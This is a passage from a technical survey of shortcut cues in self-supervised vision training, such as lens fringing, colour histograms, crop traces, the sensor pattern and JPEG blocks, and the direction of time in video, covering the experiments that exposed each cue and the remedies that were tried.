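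They also trained a network for the rotation task on a million frames from YouTube videos, which contain more logos, credits and black bars than ImageNet does. This network was worse at recognising ImageNet's objects than one trained on ImageNet photographs, but adding the image-altering network reduced the difference by about half.

### Shared colours in contrastive training

Around 2020, research moved from such puzzles to contrastive training. A program takes two random crops from one photograph and distorts each separately. The network must give these two crops similar lists of numbers, and give crops from other photographs different ones. SimCLR, published in 2020, is the best-known method of this type. The network no longer has to predict a crop's position, which fringing can reveal.

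Even without fringing, a network can match crops by their colour histograms, the share of pixels that have each colour, because two crops of a beach contain much the same blues and yellows. This is a shortcut but not strictly an artificial cue, since these colours, unlike fringing, belong to the scene. The standard remedy is to randomly change the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each crop, and to turn some crops grey.

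Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, trace this remedy to the patch task and its colour fringes. They note that in earlier experiments, leaving out a single distortion, such as the colour changes, lowered ImageNet accuracy by at least 10 points. But the full set may not be necessary, since *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports good results from only cropping and occasional conversion to grey.

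When Minderer and colleagues applied their method to SimCLR, the image-altering network reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail. SimCLR's designers had chosen very similar distortions by hand. The method brought no further gain on ImageNet, but it raised the average score on 19 other tasks from 48.8 to 51.5.

*An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) suggests that colour changes, besides blocking a shortcut, bring different photographs of the same kind of object closer together. If one dog is brown and another grey, random recolouring can make a crop of one resemble a crop of the other. In the paper's model, when a crop shows only one kind of thing, adding colour changes to cropping halves the smallest distance between two photographs of the same kind of object. The effect is weaker when a picture contains several things, which partly explains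 why colour changes need cropping to be useful. The paper cites SimCLR's accuracy as 56.3% with both cropping and colour changes, and 18.8% with colour changes alone.

In masked-image training, a program hides parts of a photograph and the network fills in either the missing pixels or a description of them. The network doesn't match crops, so there is no second crop whose colours could give away the answer, and these methods don't use colour distortion. DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta (a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use), learns both to match crops of the same photograph and to fill in hidden parts.

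Moutakanni and colleagues used DINOv2 to test whether colour distortion is still needed when there is plenty of data. In one version of the training, all crops of a photograph received the same distortion, so their colours still matched and the network could still use the histogram shortcut. Accuracy on ImageNet was a little lower than with the usual recipe but stayed well above 80%. Another version only cropped the images and hid parts of them, without changing their colours. It reached 84.0% when trained on the larger edition of ImageNet, which has about 22,000 categories, and this version did better than the usual one on five of six collections of satellite and medical images. They conclude that distortions help mainly by making a dataset effectively larger, and only secondarily by forcing the network to ignore colour. Hiding parts of the images may also have helped, since a colour histogram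 is not enough to fill them in.

*Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINOv2 and its predecessor, still names the reliance on hand-made distortions as an important limitation. However, *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) gives a reason to keep them. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet's labels with different sets of distortions and tested how much camera settings and image processing affected their output. Colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey together greatly reduced both effects, while blurring alone did little to reduce the effect of camera settings. An encoder trained without these distortions may therefore score well on ImageNet and still carry more traces of the camera, but Moutakanni and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test for such traces.

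Stojnić and colleagues adapted the adversarial training used by Minderer and colleagues to encoders that are already trained, altering the encoder's output instead of the photograph. A classifier learns to predict the JPEG settings from the output, while a small added layer learns to change the output so that the classifier fails. This made several widely used encoders less sensitive to JPEG settings. Unlike the image-altering network, the method needs labels for the trace to be removed, so Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the photographs themselves to get them.

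## Networks trained to detect cropped photographs from lens traces

The remedies for colour fringing all prevent networks from using traces of the lens. In *Dissecting Image Crops*, whose conference version appeared in 2021, Basile Van Hoorick and Carl Vondrick instead trained networks to use these traces to detect whether a photograph had been cropped. The same traces had spoiled the patch task. Cropping one side of a photograph moves the lens axis away from the centre of the picture, and a network that can infer where patches were originally positioned relative to the lens can detect this shift.

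### The photographs and the networks

Uncropped photographs are hard to find because cropping is a normal part of editing. Van Hoorick and Vondrick searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the 10,000 most common English words and downloaded about 1.3 million pictures, at 2,048 pixels on the longer side. They kept the roughly 700,000 with an aspect ratio of 3:2, which matches the sensor in most digital camera systems, and turned portrait-format pictures on their side. Pictures cropped to 3:2 also pass this filter, and the researchers accept that the collection contains some. The filter removes most phone photographs, since phones usually record in 4:3.

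The program then cropped half of the photographs at random, keeping between 50% and 90% of each side. Another version of *Dissecting Image Crops* specifies that every crop touches a border of the original. This rules out central crops, which would leave the lens axis in the middle, so the results apply only to off-centre crops.

Two networks process each picture. The patch network receives 16 patches, each 96 pixels wide, from the centres of a four-by-four grid. It turns each patch into 64 numbers and predicts which cell of the original photograph the patch came from. The thumbnail network turns the whole picture, reduced to 224 by 149 pixels, into another 64 numbers. At that size the picture still shows the composition but is too coarse to show fringes. A small third network takes all 17 sets of numbers, 1,088 in total, and estimates the probability that the picture is a crop and where the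 crop's four borders lay in the original. Training reduces the errors in patch position, borders and crop probability together.

If a crop keeps the top left quarter of a photograph, a perfect patch network would place all 16 patches in the four top left cells, although they came from all over the cropped picture. Light crops are much harder to detect. If a crop keeps 90% of each side, none of the 16 patch centres moves into a different cell, so the third network has to use finer differences within the lists of numbers.

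### Where position prediction works

The patch network identified the right cell for about 21% of patches, compared with 6% by chance. Like Doersch and colleagues' coordinate network, it did well on only some photographs. Accuracy rose steeply when Van Hoorick and Vondrick counted only the network's most confident predictions. These mostly came from sharp patches with many edges, often with visible fringes. The network was uncertain about smooth or blurred patches, which show little fringing.

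Converting the test photographs to grey lowered position accuracy from 21% to 15%, a loss of roughly 6 of the 15 points above chance. The conversion removed all colour information, including blue skies as well as the colour fringes. Part of the loss may also have occurred because the network had trained only on colour photographs.

The examples suggest that the network uses fringing, but they can't prove it. A patch full of twigs has sharp edges that show fringes, but its content also gives clues to its position in the frame. A network that ignored the lens and recognised twigs might be confident about the same patches.

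### Exaggerating one lens fault at a time

To separate the two explanations, Van Hoorick and Vondrick exaggerated one lens fault at a time in 3,500 test photographs before cropping them. The networks and the content of each photograph stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the exaggerated fault.

Shrinking the green channel slightly towards the centre considerably improved position prediction. Enlarging the red or blue channel also helped, and it produces the same kind of fringe. This is good evidence that the network had learned to read fringes from real photographs, where green most often shrinks. The altered images were unfamiliar to the network, but that is unlikely to explain a rise in accuracy. Accuracy fell again when the added fringing became unrealistically strong.

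The test shows that the network responds to fringing, but not how much of its 21% accuracy depends on the fringing already in the photographs. Measuring that would require removing the natural fringes without changing the other colours.

Crop detection improved whether the green channel was shrunk or enlarged. Reversing the fringes should make the patch network place each patch on the opposite side of the centre, but the overall pattern stays symmetrical for an uncropped picture and lopsided for an off-centre crop. The third network can detect the lopsidedness without knowing which way the colours moved. The thumbnail network was unaffected, as expected, because a fringe one pixel wide in a photograph of 2,048 pixels is only about a tenth of a pixel wide in the thumbnail.

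They tested vignetting in the same way. They divided the brightness of every pixel by

*g*(*r*) = 1 + 2.0625*r*² + 8.75*r*⁴ + 0.0313*r*⁶

where *r* is the distance from the centre, with *r* = 1 at the corners. In words, the divisor is 1 at the centre, so nothing changes there, and it grows faster and faster towards the corners. Halfway to a corner it is about 2.1, which leaves just under half the brightness. In the corner it is 11.8, which leaves about 8%. They varied the strength by mixing the darkened picture with the original.

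Stronger vignetting helped the patch network, because the direction in which a patch gets brighter points to the centre of the lens. But crop detection improved only a little at first, then got slightly worse as the vignetting grew stronger. Van Hoorick and Vondrick attribute this to modern cameras correcting vignetting well, which made the darkened pictures look unlike anything in the training data. Dark corners, unlike fringes, also remain visible in a thumbnail, and they hurt the thumbnail network more than they helped the patch network.

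The thumbnail network could in principle have used vignetting, since a picture with dark corners on only one side has very likely been cropped on the other. It was apparently trained on too few such pictures to learn this. Exaggerating a fault at test time therefore measures what a network has learned to use, which may be much less than the information the fault provides. The same kind of test on barrel and pincushion distortion, where the lens bends straight lines, gave results too noisy to interpret.

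### Lens traces and photographers' habits

On ordinary Flickr photographs, the combined network was right about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The thumbnail network alone reached 79% and the patch network alone 77%. Sixteen people who judged 100 of the photographs reached 67%.

The thumbnail network's score comes largely from how people take pictures. They put faces near the middle, hold the camera level and avoid cutting a person in half, so a picture with half a face at its border looks cropped. To test how much the networks depended on these habits, Van Hoorick and Vondrick took their own photographs with two phones, a Samsung Galaxy S8 and a Google Pixel 4. Some had normal compositions, while others were deliberately tilted or showed only a texture or a smooth surface such as a white wall.

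| Test photographs | Combined (%) | Thumbnail (%) | Patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 86 | 79 | 77 |
| Flickr, without people | 81 | 75 | 73 |
| Phone, upright | 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Phone, strong perspective lines | 82 | 75 | 79 |
| Phone, tilted | 71 | 58 | 70 |
| Phone, texture | 66 | 54 | 67 |
| Phone, smooth | 50 | 51 | 55 |

Tilting the camera lowered the thumbnail network's accuracy by 14 points and the patch network's by only 6. On textures, which have no composition, the thumbnail network was close to guessing, but the patch network still reached 67%. Smooth surfaces gave both networks little usable information. These results are consistent with the thumbnail network relying mostly on composition and the patch network mostly on finer traces. Removing colour from the Flickr test photographs also supports this, since it lowered the patch network's accuracy by 5 points and the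 thumbnail network's by 1.

The phone sets have only 15 to 127 pictures each. Some results differ by up to 8 points in the other version of *Dissecting Image Crops*, where the sets differ slightly in size. In that version, the patch network scores only 59% on textures, which is not far above chance for so few pictures. The contrast between thumbnails (59%) and patches (69%) on tilted photographs is more reliable. The drop on Flickr photographs without people is also uncertain, because that set had only 100 pictures and a difference of 4 or 5 points could be chance.

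### Guards against other shortcuts

Cropping a photograph by program changes more than its content and the position of the lens axis. Van Hoorick and Vondrick found several ways in which a network could use these side effects, and tried to block each one:

- A crop has fewer pixels than the original. The program resized every picture, cropped or not, to a random width between 1,024 and 2,048 pixels.
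- JPEG compression works in blocks of eight by eight pixels, and the position of the block edges could reveal where a patch came from. The program moved each patch randomly by up to 8 pixels.
- Shrinking a picture leaves faint traces that depend on its earlier size. Before making a thumbnail, the program resized the picture three times to random dimensions, each time with a randomly chosen method.
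- The combined network could compare the scale of the patches with that of the thumbnail, because a patch covers a larger share of a cropped picture. A separate random resizing of the picture used for the patches prevented this.
- Networks train on groups of examples. When all patches in a group came from the same cell, training accuracy became suspiciously high, while accuracy on held-back photographs did not. Van Hoorick and Vondrick suspect batch normalisation, a step that rescales numbers using averages over the group and so lets information leak between examples. Mixing the 16 cells in every group solved the problem.

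A control experiment tested whether the thumbnail network was relying on image size. It replaced each cropped picture with the whole picture, rescaled to the size the crop would have had. Accuracy fell to 50%, so the network had not been using the size.

They report no such control for the patch network, and the image sizes they give would allow a shortcut. The program resizes images to a width between 1,024 and 2,048 pixels, so it never enlarges an original that is 2,048 pixels wide. A crop that keeps half the width starts at 1,024 pixels, so the program nearly always enlarges it, which makes it slightly blurry. Averaged over all crop sizes, the program enlarges 60% of the crops. A network that recognised enlargement perfectly would classify those crops and all the originals correctly, reaching 80% accuracy without using the lens.

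The patch network's 77% may therefore include some detection of enlargement. Enlargement would also be easier to detect on textures than on a white wall, so the phone results don't rule it out. The tests with exaggerated fringes still show that lens traces contribute, since resizing was the same with and without the added fringes.

### Whether the traces are an opportunity

Van Hoorick and Vondrick write that such shortcuts are "not bugs, but instead an opportunity". They give two cases from the news in which cropping changed a photograph's message. One crop removed a Ugandan climate activist, and the other removed a large stick that a demonstrator was holding. An off-centre fringe pattern is physical evidence of this kind of cropping. *Pixel-Inconsistency Modeling for Image Manipulation Localization* (2023) describes chromatic aberration as a widely studied sign of forgery.

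The argument works for lens traces but not for composition. A photographer may cut a face in half on purpose, and a network that labels the picture as cropped for that reason relies on conventions of composition, which a forensic examiner would consider a shortcut. The combined network uses both lens traces and composition, so its 86% overstates how well it can detect cropping from physical evidence.

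Accuracy measured on a collection in which half the photographs are cropped can also mislead when crops are rarer. If only 100 out of 1,000 photographs were crops and the network were right 86% of the time on both kinds, it would flag 86 crops and 126 untouched pictures, so most of the flags would be wrong. Even a correct flag is little evidence of intent, since most crops are harmless. Some happen inside the camera. Android's *CaptureRequest* documentation describes the settings that apps can send to a phone's camera, including one that records only part of the sensor and another that automatically crops and zooms to keep subjects in the centre. Van Hoorick and Vondrick define a crop as any departure from what the sensor captured, so their network ought to flag such pictures, although nobody has edited them.

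*On the exploitation of DCT statistics for cropping detectors* (2024) detects cropping without lens traces. It estimates a picture's original resolution from statistics of the frequency transform that JPEG uses, and infers from this whether the picture was cropped.

### What lens correction in phones does to the traces

Phones correct lens faults in software before they save a photograph. According to Android, all devices have a control for correcting colour fringes, and many phones also have controls for vignetting and distortion. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) attributes vignetting partly to the camera body, which blocks some of the light that arrives at an angle. The results on the white-wall photographs are consistent with software correction. Vignetting is easiest to see on a plain surface, yet the patch network scored only 55% there, and 50%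 in the other version. Either the two phones had removed the vignetting, or the network had never learned to use it.

Correction does not remove every lens fault. Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era*, simulated phone telephoto cameras and found that conventional processing left small text unreadable, partly because of uncorrected colour fringing. A network trained for the particular lens made the text legible. The researchers work for Glass Imaging, which develops such networks. Their conventional baseline did not correct for the lens, so real phones may do better. They measured sharpness but did not test whether the remaining blur reveals a patch's position.

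Lens blur could well reveal position in the frame. In *Learning Lens Blur Fields*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how phone lenses blur a point of light, using raw sensor data from before the phone's own corrections. They found that the blur varies across the frame, and even between two phones of the same model. *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026) compared programs that remove lens faults and found that they do worse when the faults vary more across the frame, while the severity of colour fringing made no clear difference. The lenses that reveal most about position may therefore be the hardest to correct.

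Correcting lens distortion can itself leave a trace, because a program straightens bent lines by moving pixels and calculating new values from their neighbours. Lorch and Böhme (2024), in *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?*, report that these traces are strongest at the long ends of the frame. They also found an oval in the centre of the pattern shared by many iPhone 6+ pictures, and think it may come from distortion correction. Such corrections shift the pixels, which makes it harder to match a picture to its camera by sensor noise. Montibeller and Pérez-González (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Camera Attribution under Complex Radial Distortion Corrections*, divide a photograph into concentric rings to undo the corrections.

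Phone software also adds patterns unrelated to the lens. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) found diagonal patterns shared by several Samsung models, which can make a photograph appear to come from the wrong phone. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) studied the noise that the iPhone's portrait mode adds, and proposes using it to find altered parts of a picture. Distortion correction is more promising for crop detection because it follows the lens axis. Cropping should therefore move its traces off centre, as it does colour fringes, even in a photograph whose colours line up perfectly.

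## Mirrored photographs and the traces of sensor and JPEG processing

Two processing steps leave traces in almost every digital photograph, whatever the lens. One fills in colours that the sensor did not record, and the other compresses the picture as a JPEG. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, showed that these traces can reveal whether somebody has mirrored a picture, swapping left and right. They had set out to study what photographs show, and wanted to know how far real collections are from being symmetric. They call a collection symmetric if every picture is as likely to occur as its mirror image. Pictures of a hand holding a pencil break this symmetry because most people are right-handed, but pictures of a hand on its own don't, because left and right hands are about equally common.

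### The mirror task

Lin and colleagues took 700,000 photographs of people from Instagram, kept 5,000 for testing and used nine tenths of the rest for training. They mirrored each photograph with a program and trained a network to distinguish the originals from the mirrored copies, so chance accuracy was 50%. Processing both versions of a photograph in the same training step raised accuracy considerably, presumably because the two differ only in what mirroring changes.

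Networks trained from random weights always came to rely on faint signals that had little to do with the content. The researchers therefore started from a network already trained to recognize ImageNet's objects, hoping that it would use those objects instead. They reduced every photograph to 512 by 512 pixels, and the network scored 92%, which is surprisingly high for a task that people find hard.

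To find out why, the researchers made heat maps showing which parts of a picture contribute most to the right answer. The maps often highlighted the corners. They then replaced the resized photographs with random crops of 512 by 512 pixels, and accuracy dropped to 80%. Many of the most confident answers now depended on text in the photographs, so the researchers used a text detector to remove photographs that contained it. They also tested all three networks on photographs from Flickr, without further training.

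| Photographs used | Instagram (%) | Flickr (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Resized | 92 | 57 |
| Randomly cropped | 80 | 59 |
| Randomly cropped, no writing | 74 | 55 |

The 12 points lost through cropping may overstate the effect of the artificial cue, because a crop also removes content, such as a sign at the edge of the picture. But the network trained on resized photographs did no better on Flickr than the one trained on crops. If its advantage on Instagram had come from content, some of it should have carried over to Flickr, so it more likely came from something particular to the Instagram files.

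### The sensor pattern and the JPEG blocks

A camera sensor usually measures only one colour at each pixel. The grid of coloured filters over the sensor, called the Bayer pattern, repeats every two pixels in both directions. Green and red alternate in one row, and blue and green in the next. The camera calculates the two missing colours of each pixel from its neighbours, a step called demosaicing. In the simplest method, a missing red value between two red pixels is their average. Filled-in values are therefore easier to predict from their neighbours than measured ones, and this difference repeats with the pattern.

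JPEG compression converts the picture into one channel for brightness and two for colour, and usually halves the resolution of the colour channels. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, starting from the top left. It describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave, which saves space but introduces small errors. Because it rounds each block separately, faint steps appear at the block boundaries. According to *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* (2020), forensic examiners can use such traces to tell whether a picture was JPEG-compressed and whether the block grids of two compressions line up.

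If an image's width is not a multiple of eight, JPEG software pads the last block when saving the file and removes the padding when opening it, as *Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points* (2025) describes. The incomplete block is always on the right, so mirroring the finished picture moves it to the left.

### Why the order of mirroring and processing matters

If a camera stamped the same asymmetric watermark on every photograph, a network could detect mirrored copies even if the scenes were symmetric. Lin and colleagues worked out a general test for whether a processing step has this effect.

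Let *x* be a picture before processing, *T* the act of mirroring and *J* the processing. The training program mirrors finished files, which gives *T*(*J*(*x*)). If the scene itself had been mirrored before the camera processed it, the result would be *J*(*T*(*x*)). The processing adds no cue if the two are the same for every picture:

*J*(*T*(*x*)) = *T*(*J*(*x*))

If *x* and *T*(*x*) are equally common in a collection, then *J*(*x*) and *J*(*T*(*x*)) are equally common after processing. By the equation, *J*(*T*(*x*)) is the mirror image of *J*(*x*), so every processed picture is as common as its mirror image, and no network can do better than guess. This holds even when compression turns several originals into the same file, because their mirror images also become one file, with the same total frequency.

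If the equation fails, the processing may or may not add a cue. The equation fails for a program that always keeps the left half of a picture, because mirroring the picture first would leave the mirrored right half instead of the mirrored left half. But if the program chooses between the left and right halves at random, a symmetric collection stays symmetric.

JPEG compression fails the test for a picture 10 pixels wide. In the rows below, the numbers are the original pixel columns and the bar marks the block boundary.

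- Compressed as shot: 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 9 10
- Compressed, then mirrored: 10 9 | 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1
- Mirrored, then compressed: 10 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 | 2 1

In a picture 10 pixels wide, the JPEG block boundary falls after the eighth pixel in an original and after the second in a mirrored copy, so a network that detects the boundary can tell whether the picture was mirrored. In a picture 16 pixels wide, the boundary is in the middle and mirroring leaves it there. At 24 pixels, mirroring still moves the colour boundary from after pixel 16 to after pixel 8, because each block in the half-resolution colour channels covers 16 pixels of the picture. The brightness boundaries, after pixels 8 and 16, only swap places. The width therefore has to be a multiple of 16 for mirroring to leave both sets of boundaries unchanged.

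The sensor pattern has a different rule. In a row 10 pixels wide, with G for pixels that measured green and R for red:

- As shot: G R G R G R G R G R
- Mirrored afterwards: R G R G R G R G R G

If the scene had been mirrored instead, the filters would have stayed in place and the row would still have started with green, so demosaicing fails the test at this width. A row of nine pixels starts and ends with green and has the same pattern in both directions, so demosaicing passes at odd widths, as long as the method of filling in colours treats left and right alike.

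No multiple of 16 is odd, so no width lets both steps pass. Lin and colleagues confirmed these rules by subtracting *T*(*J*(*x*)) from *J*(*T*(*x*)) for random-noise images of many sizes. The difference was zero at odd widths for demosaicing and at multiples of 16 for JPEG, but never for the two combined.

The argument also applies to changes other than mirroring. Lin and colleagues use it to explain the colour fringes in the patch-position task, where the change is a shift. Shifting a scene sideways before it passes through the lens gives different fringes from shifting the finished picture. Similarly, reversing a video before compression can give a different result from reversing it afterwards, because the compression works forwards in time.

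### Networks trained on noise

A failed test shows that a cue may exist, not that a network can learn it. Lin and colleagues therefore trained networks, starting from random weights, on square pictures of random noise. Noise has no content and is just as likely as its mirror image, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from the processing. The project's code page, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, gives these accuracies:

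| Picture width (pixels) | Demosaicing (%) | JPEG (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 112 | 99 | 50 | 99 |
| 512, random crops | 50 | 50 | 99 |

The first three rows match the rules exactly. For the last row, the program cut random windows from processed noise pictures 576 pixels wide, leaving out a 16-pixel border to exclude the incomplete blocks.

Random cropping removes either cue on its own because it hides where the grid started. A crop begins on a green or a red pixel equally often whether or not the picture is mirrored, and a block boundary can fall anywhere in it. But cropping doesn't change how the two grids line up with each other. JPEG blocks are eight pixels wide, an even number, so in a row that starts with green, every complete block in an original is G R G R G R G R. In the mirrored copy, every complete block in that row is R G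 R G R G R G, so one complete block is enough to tell the two apart, wherever the crop came from.

### How much of this carries over to real photographs

Lin and colleagues expect the result for noise to apply to real photographs, since most cameras perform both steps. This is a reasonable warning, but they didn't test how much the combined trace contributes there, and there are several reasons to expect less than 99%.

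The alignment shows whether a photograph was mirrored only if all the cameras' sensor patterns start with the same colour. A sensor whose pattern starts with a row of red and green above a row of green and blue produces originals with the same alignment as mirrored copies from the sensor in the example. In a collection with equal numbers of photographs from both sensors, a network could use the alignment only if it could also recognise the camera. Resizing a photograph also disturbs the regular pattern, and any later compression adds a new block grid.

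The mosaic trace must also survive compression. *Forgery Detection by Internal Positional Learning of Demosaicing Traces* (2022) reports that even recent forensic methods failed to detect it after JPEG compression at very high quality. Random noise varies strongly from pixel to pixel, which may make filled-in values unusually easy to recognise. A network trained for the purpose might also detect a trace that those methods missed.

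Lin and colleagues tested a fixed formula for demosaicing, but neural networks now often do this job (Fan and Zhang, 2026, *Efficient Deep Demosaicing with Spatially Downsampled Isotropic Networks*). Such a network need not treat left and right alike. According to a footnote in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023), layers that move two pixels at a time typically start at the left edge and, if the width is even, don't reach the right edge. Mirroring the input then only approximately mirrors the output. A camera that uses such layers could leave a left–right trace that the rule about odd widths doesn't cover.

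Lorch and Böhme provide indirect evidence that mirroring matters little for some forensic tasks. They trained networks to detect hidden messages, identify camera models and recognise synthetic images. When they rotated the test pictures by 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 91% to 78% for hidden messages, from 94% to 85% for camera models and from 100% to 67% for synthetic images. When they retrained all three networks without any mirrored examples, accuracy did not fall on mirrored pictures.

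The difference between turning and mirroring fits how JPEG works. JPEG's usual rounding table treats horizontal and vertical waves differently, and a quarter turn swaps the two, while mirroring leaves horizontal waves horizontal. But the mirrored pictures may still have contained a trace of mirroring, since detecting it would not have helped the networks with their tasks. Lorch and Böhme also found that rounding errors in a fast JPEG mode differ between the left and right halves of a block. Some software may therefore leave a cue even without demosaicing, though Lin and colleagues' networks found none in cropped JPEG noise.

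### Writing, clothes and faces

Real photographs also contain plenty of legitimate evidence. To find it, Lin and colleagues took the network trained on crops without writing and located the hottest point of each test photograph's heat map. They sorted the network's descriptions of these points, 2,048 numbers each, into 500 groups of similar ones. Several groups had an obvious explanation:

- People usually wear a watch on the left wrist.
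- Shirts with buttoned collars tend to button on a consistent side, and shirt pockets formed another group.
- People photographing themselves in a mirror hold their phones in a particular way.

A guitar is another example, because the instrument is nearly symmetric but the player's left hand is usually on the fretboard. Text was the strongest cue, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the mirror task could train a text detector for almost any script without human labels.

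Some groups consisted of faces, and nothing visible explained the network's answers. The researchers therefore trained a network on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits, and it reached 81% accuracy. FFHQ's makers had selected the portraits with a face detector, which might favour faces turned to one side. The network reached only 60% on LFW, another face dataset, so much of what it had learned was probably specific to FFHQ, though the pictures also differed in size and quality.

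Lin and colleagues checked two possible explanations for the face result. About two thirds of the portraits they inspected with a visible parting had hair parted from left to right. Gaze-detection software found that more than two thirds of people looked towards the left. Both are plausible cues, but neither check shows how much the network's accuracy depended on them.

The remedies did not remove every artificial cue. Other groups centred on sharp edges, and the researchers suspect that the network was still using processing traces despite the cropping and its earlier training on ImageNet. The 74% accuracy for photographs without writing may partly depend on these traces. On Flickr, the same network reached 55%, which is what it would score if it classified one photograph in ten reliably and the rest at random. Flickr also has many landscapes and close-ups without people, so this figure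 understates how much clothes and watches help in photographs that show them.

### What this means for training with random mirroring

Training programs often mirror pictures at random to add variety. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) calls this one of the simplest and most effective techniques for ImageNet, but warns that it can be unsafe for pictures of digits or text. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the technique relies on the collection being symmetric, which is false to the extent that a network can detect mirroring.

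Wrongly assuming that mirrored photographs look like real ones often does little harm. A mirrored cat is still a cat, and if the program mirrors every class equally often, traces of mirroring don't help to predict the label. Recognising individual cattle is a harder case, because a cow's mirrored left flank doesn't have the same coat pattern as its right flank. *MOO* (2026), a dataset for this task, nevertheless found that training without mirroring made almost no difference. A network trained on left flanks without mirroring scored 0.99 out of 1 on left views and 0.96 on right views, compared with 0.99 on both when trained with mirroring.

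Mirroring causes errors when the label depends on the side. *SIGMA* (2026) trains a network to mark the part of a picture that an editing instruction refers to. Words such as "left" and "right" made 5.728% of the instructions sensitive to mirroring. The training program mirrored half the pictures without changing the text, so about 2.9% of training examples had an instruction that named the wrong side. The remedy was to leave pictures with such instructions unmirrored.

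In *Counting Fish with Temporal Representations of Sonar Video* (2025), plain mirroring made counts of fish swimming upstream and downstream less accurate. Far more fish swim upstream in the spawning season, and mirroring hid this imbalance. Mirroring that also inverted the lateral information in the picture improved the counts.

*A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) studied how heavy random cropping harms some classes more than others. Without random mirroring, this harm seemed to appear more slowly as cropping became more severe, although the paper describes the difference as not serious.

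The processing traces become correlated with the label when a program mirrors some classes more than others. For example, someone might balance a dataset by adding mirrored copies only to a rare class. A network could then use the reversed alignment of the sensor pattern and JPEG blocks as evidence for that class. Mirroring all classes at the same rate avoids this, and the program can balance the dataset by repeating examples from the rare class.

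## Forward or reversed video: black borders, camera movement and compression

Reversing a video flips time, just as mirroring a photograph flips left and right. Wei and colleagues asked whether a network can learn to tell whether ordinary videos are playing forward or backward without artificial cues, what it has to learn about the world to do so, and whether that knowledge is useful for other tasks. They hoped it would learn about things such as gravity or how people move. First they had to find out how well it could do the task using black borders, camera movement and compression.

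Some clips are hard to classify as forward or reversed, even in principle. Water running downhill and smoke spreading show the direction of time, but one of the paper's examples shows a train that could be moving in either direction, speeding up or braking.

### Hand-picked clips and early precautions

Three of the four researchers had worked on the question before, in *Seeing the Arrow of Time* (Pickup, Pan and colleagues, 2014). The team for that paper collected 180 YouTube clips of 6 to 10 seconds, using more than 50 search terms such as "steam train" and "demolition". They wanted the answer to depend on physics, such as friction and gravity, rather than knowledge of objects, so they avoided clips in which, for example, a car's shape shows which way it normally drives. They also rejected special effects, computer graphics and very shaky footage.

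Their best method sorted the movement in small patches of a clip into 4,000 typical patterns and counted how often each pattern occurred. A classifier learned which patterns are more common in forward video, and it reached 90%, 77% and 75% on three different test sets of 60 clips. Another method used the fact that one movement sets off several others, as when a snooker cue ball scatters the reds, more often than several merge into one. It scored between 70% and 73%.

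Pickup and colleagues already suspected that camera movement and compression could interfere, and took several precautions:

- They used only high-definition clips and shrank them to a width of 983 pixels, to remove the block edges that compression leaves.
- They aligned neighbouring frames to cancel out camera movement.
- They included 25 clips that somebody had reversed before uploading them to YouTube.
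- They filmed 13 extra videos of rolling tennis balls with a camera that compresses every frame separately, so the files could hold no trace of direction.

The reversed clips are a clever check, but there are too few of them to be conclusive. YouTube compresses a clip's frames in the order it receives them. This order matches the real direction for 155 clips and is reversed for the other 25. A program that relied only on compression traces would call all 180 clips forward and be right on 86% of them, compared with an average of 81% for the best method. The overall accuracy therefore can't rule out that compression traces helped. The accuracy on the 25 reversed clips alone would be more informative, but the paper describes only one of those results in detail. In that clip, a boy rises out of a pool amid an inverted splash, and the method classified it correctly because of how the water moved.

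Always answering "forward" would also give 86%, but the method could not benefit from this imbalance. It scores each clip in both directions and subtracts one score from the other, which cancels any general preference for "forward".

On the tennis-ball videos, both methods were right 12 times out of 13, which guessing would achieve about once in 585 attempts. This shows that the direction of time can be visible without compression traces. It does not rule out that the YouTube classifiers used such traces, because Pickup and colleagues trained separate classifiers for the tennis-ball videos.

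### Optical flow and the network

Wei and colleagues used a convolutional network, but gave it no pixels. Its input was optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves, horizontally and vertically, from one frame to the next. Software finds these displacements by matching the brightness of the two frames. If *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the frames and *u*(*x*) is the displacement of the point *x*, the method that Wei and colleagues used makes the following sum, in simplified form, as small as possible:

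*λ* Σ |*I*₂(*x* + *u*(*x*)) − *I*₁(*x*)| + Σ |∇*u*(*x*)|

The first part grows when brightness changes along a point's supposed path, and the second grows when neighbouring points move differently. *λ* sets the balance between them. In an area without detail, many displacements match the brightness equally well, so even faint differences in brightness can affect the result.

A ball that rolls 5, then 4, then 3 pixels to the right is slowing down. In the reversed clip it moves 3, then 4, then 5 pixels to the left, so it speeds up. The training program also mirrored clips, which made left and right equally common, so the network had to use the ball's change in speed rather than whether it moved left or right. Vertical direction is still a useful cue, because falling water is good evidence that a video is playing forwards.

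The network, called T-CAM, takes ten frames of flow at a time, or about 0.4 seconds, split into two groups. The same layers process each group, later layers combine the results, and a final step averages over the whole picture to produce one probability. This averaging lets researchers draw heat maps of its answers.

For each test video, the program repeats this for several sets of frames, discards probabilities between 40% and 60%, and takes a majority vote of the rest. Voting can make a weak cue look strong. If the program classified each of nine sets correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority vote would be correct 73% of the time.

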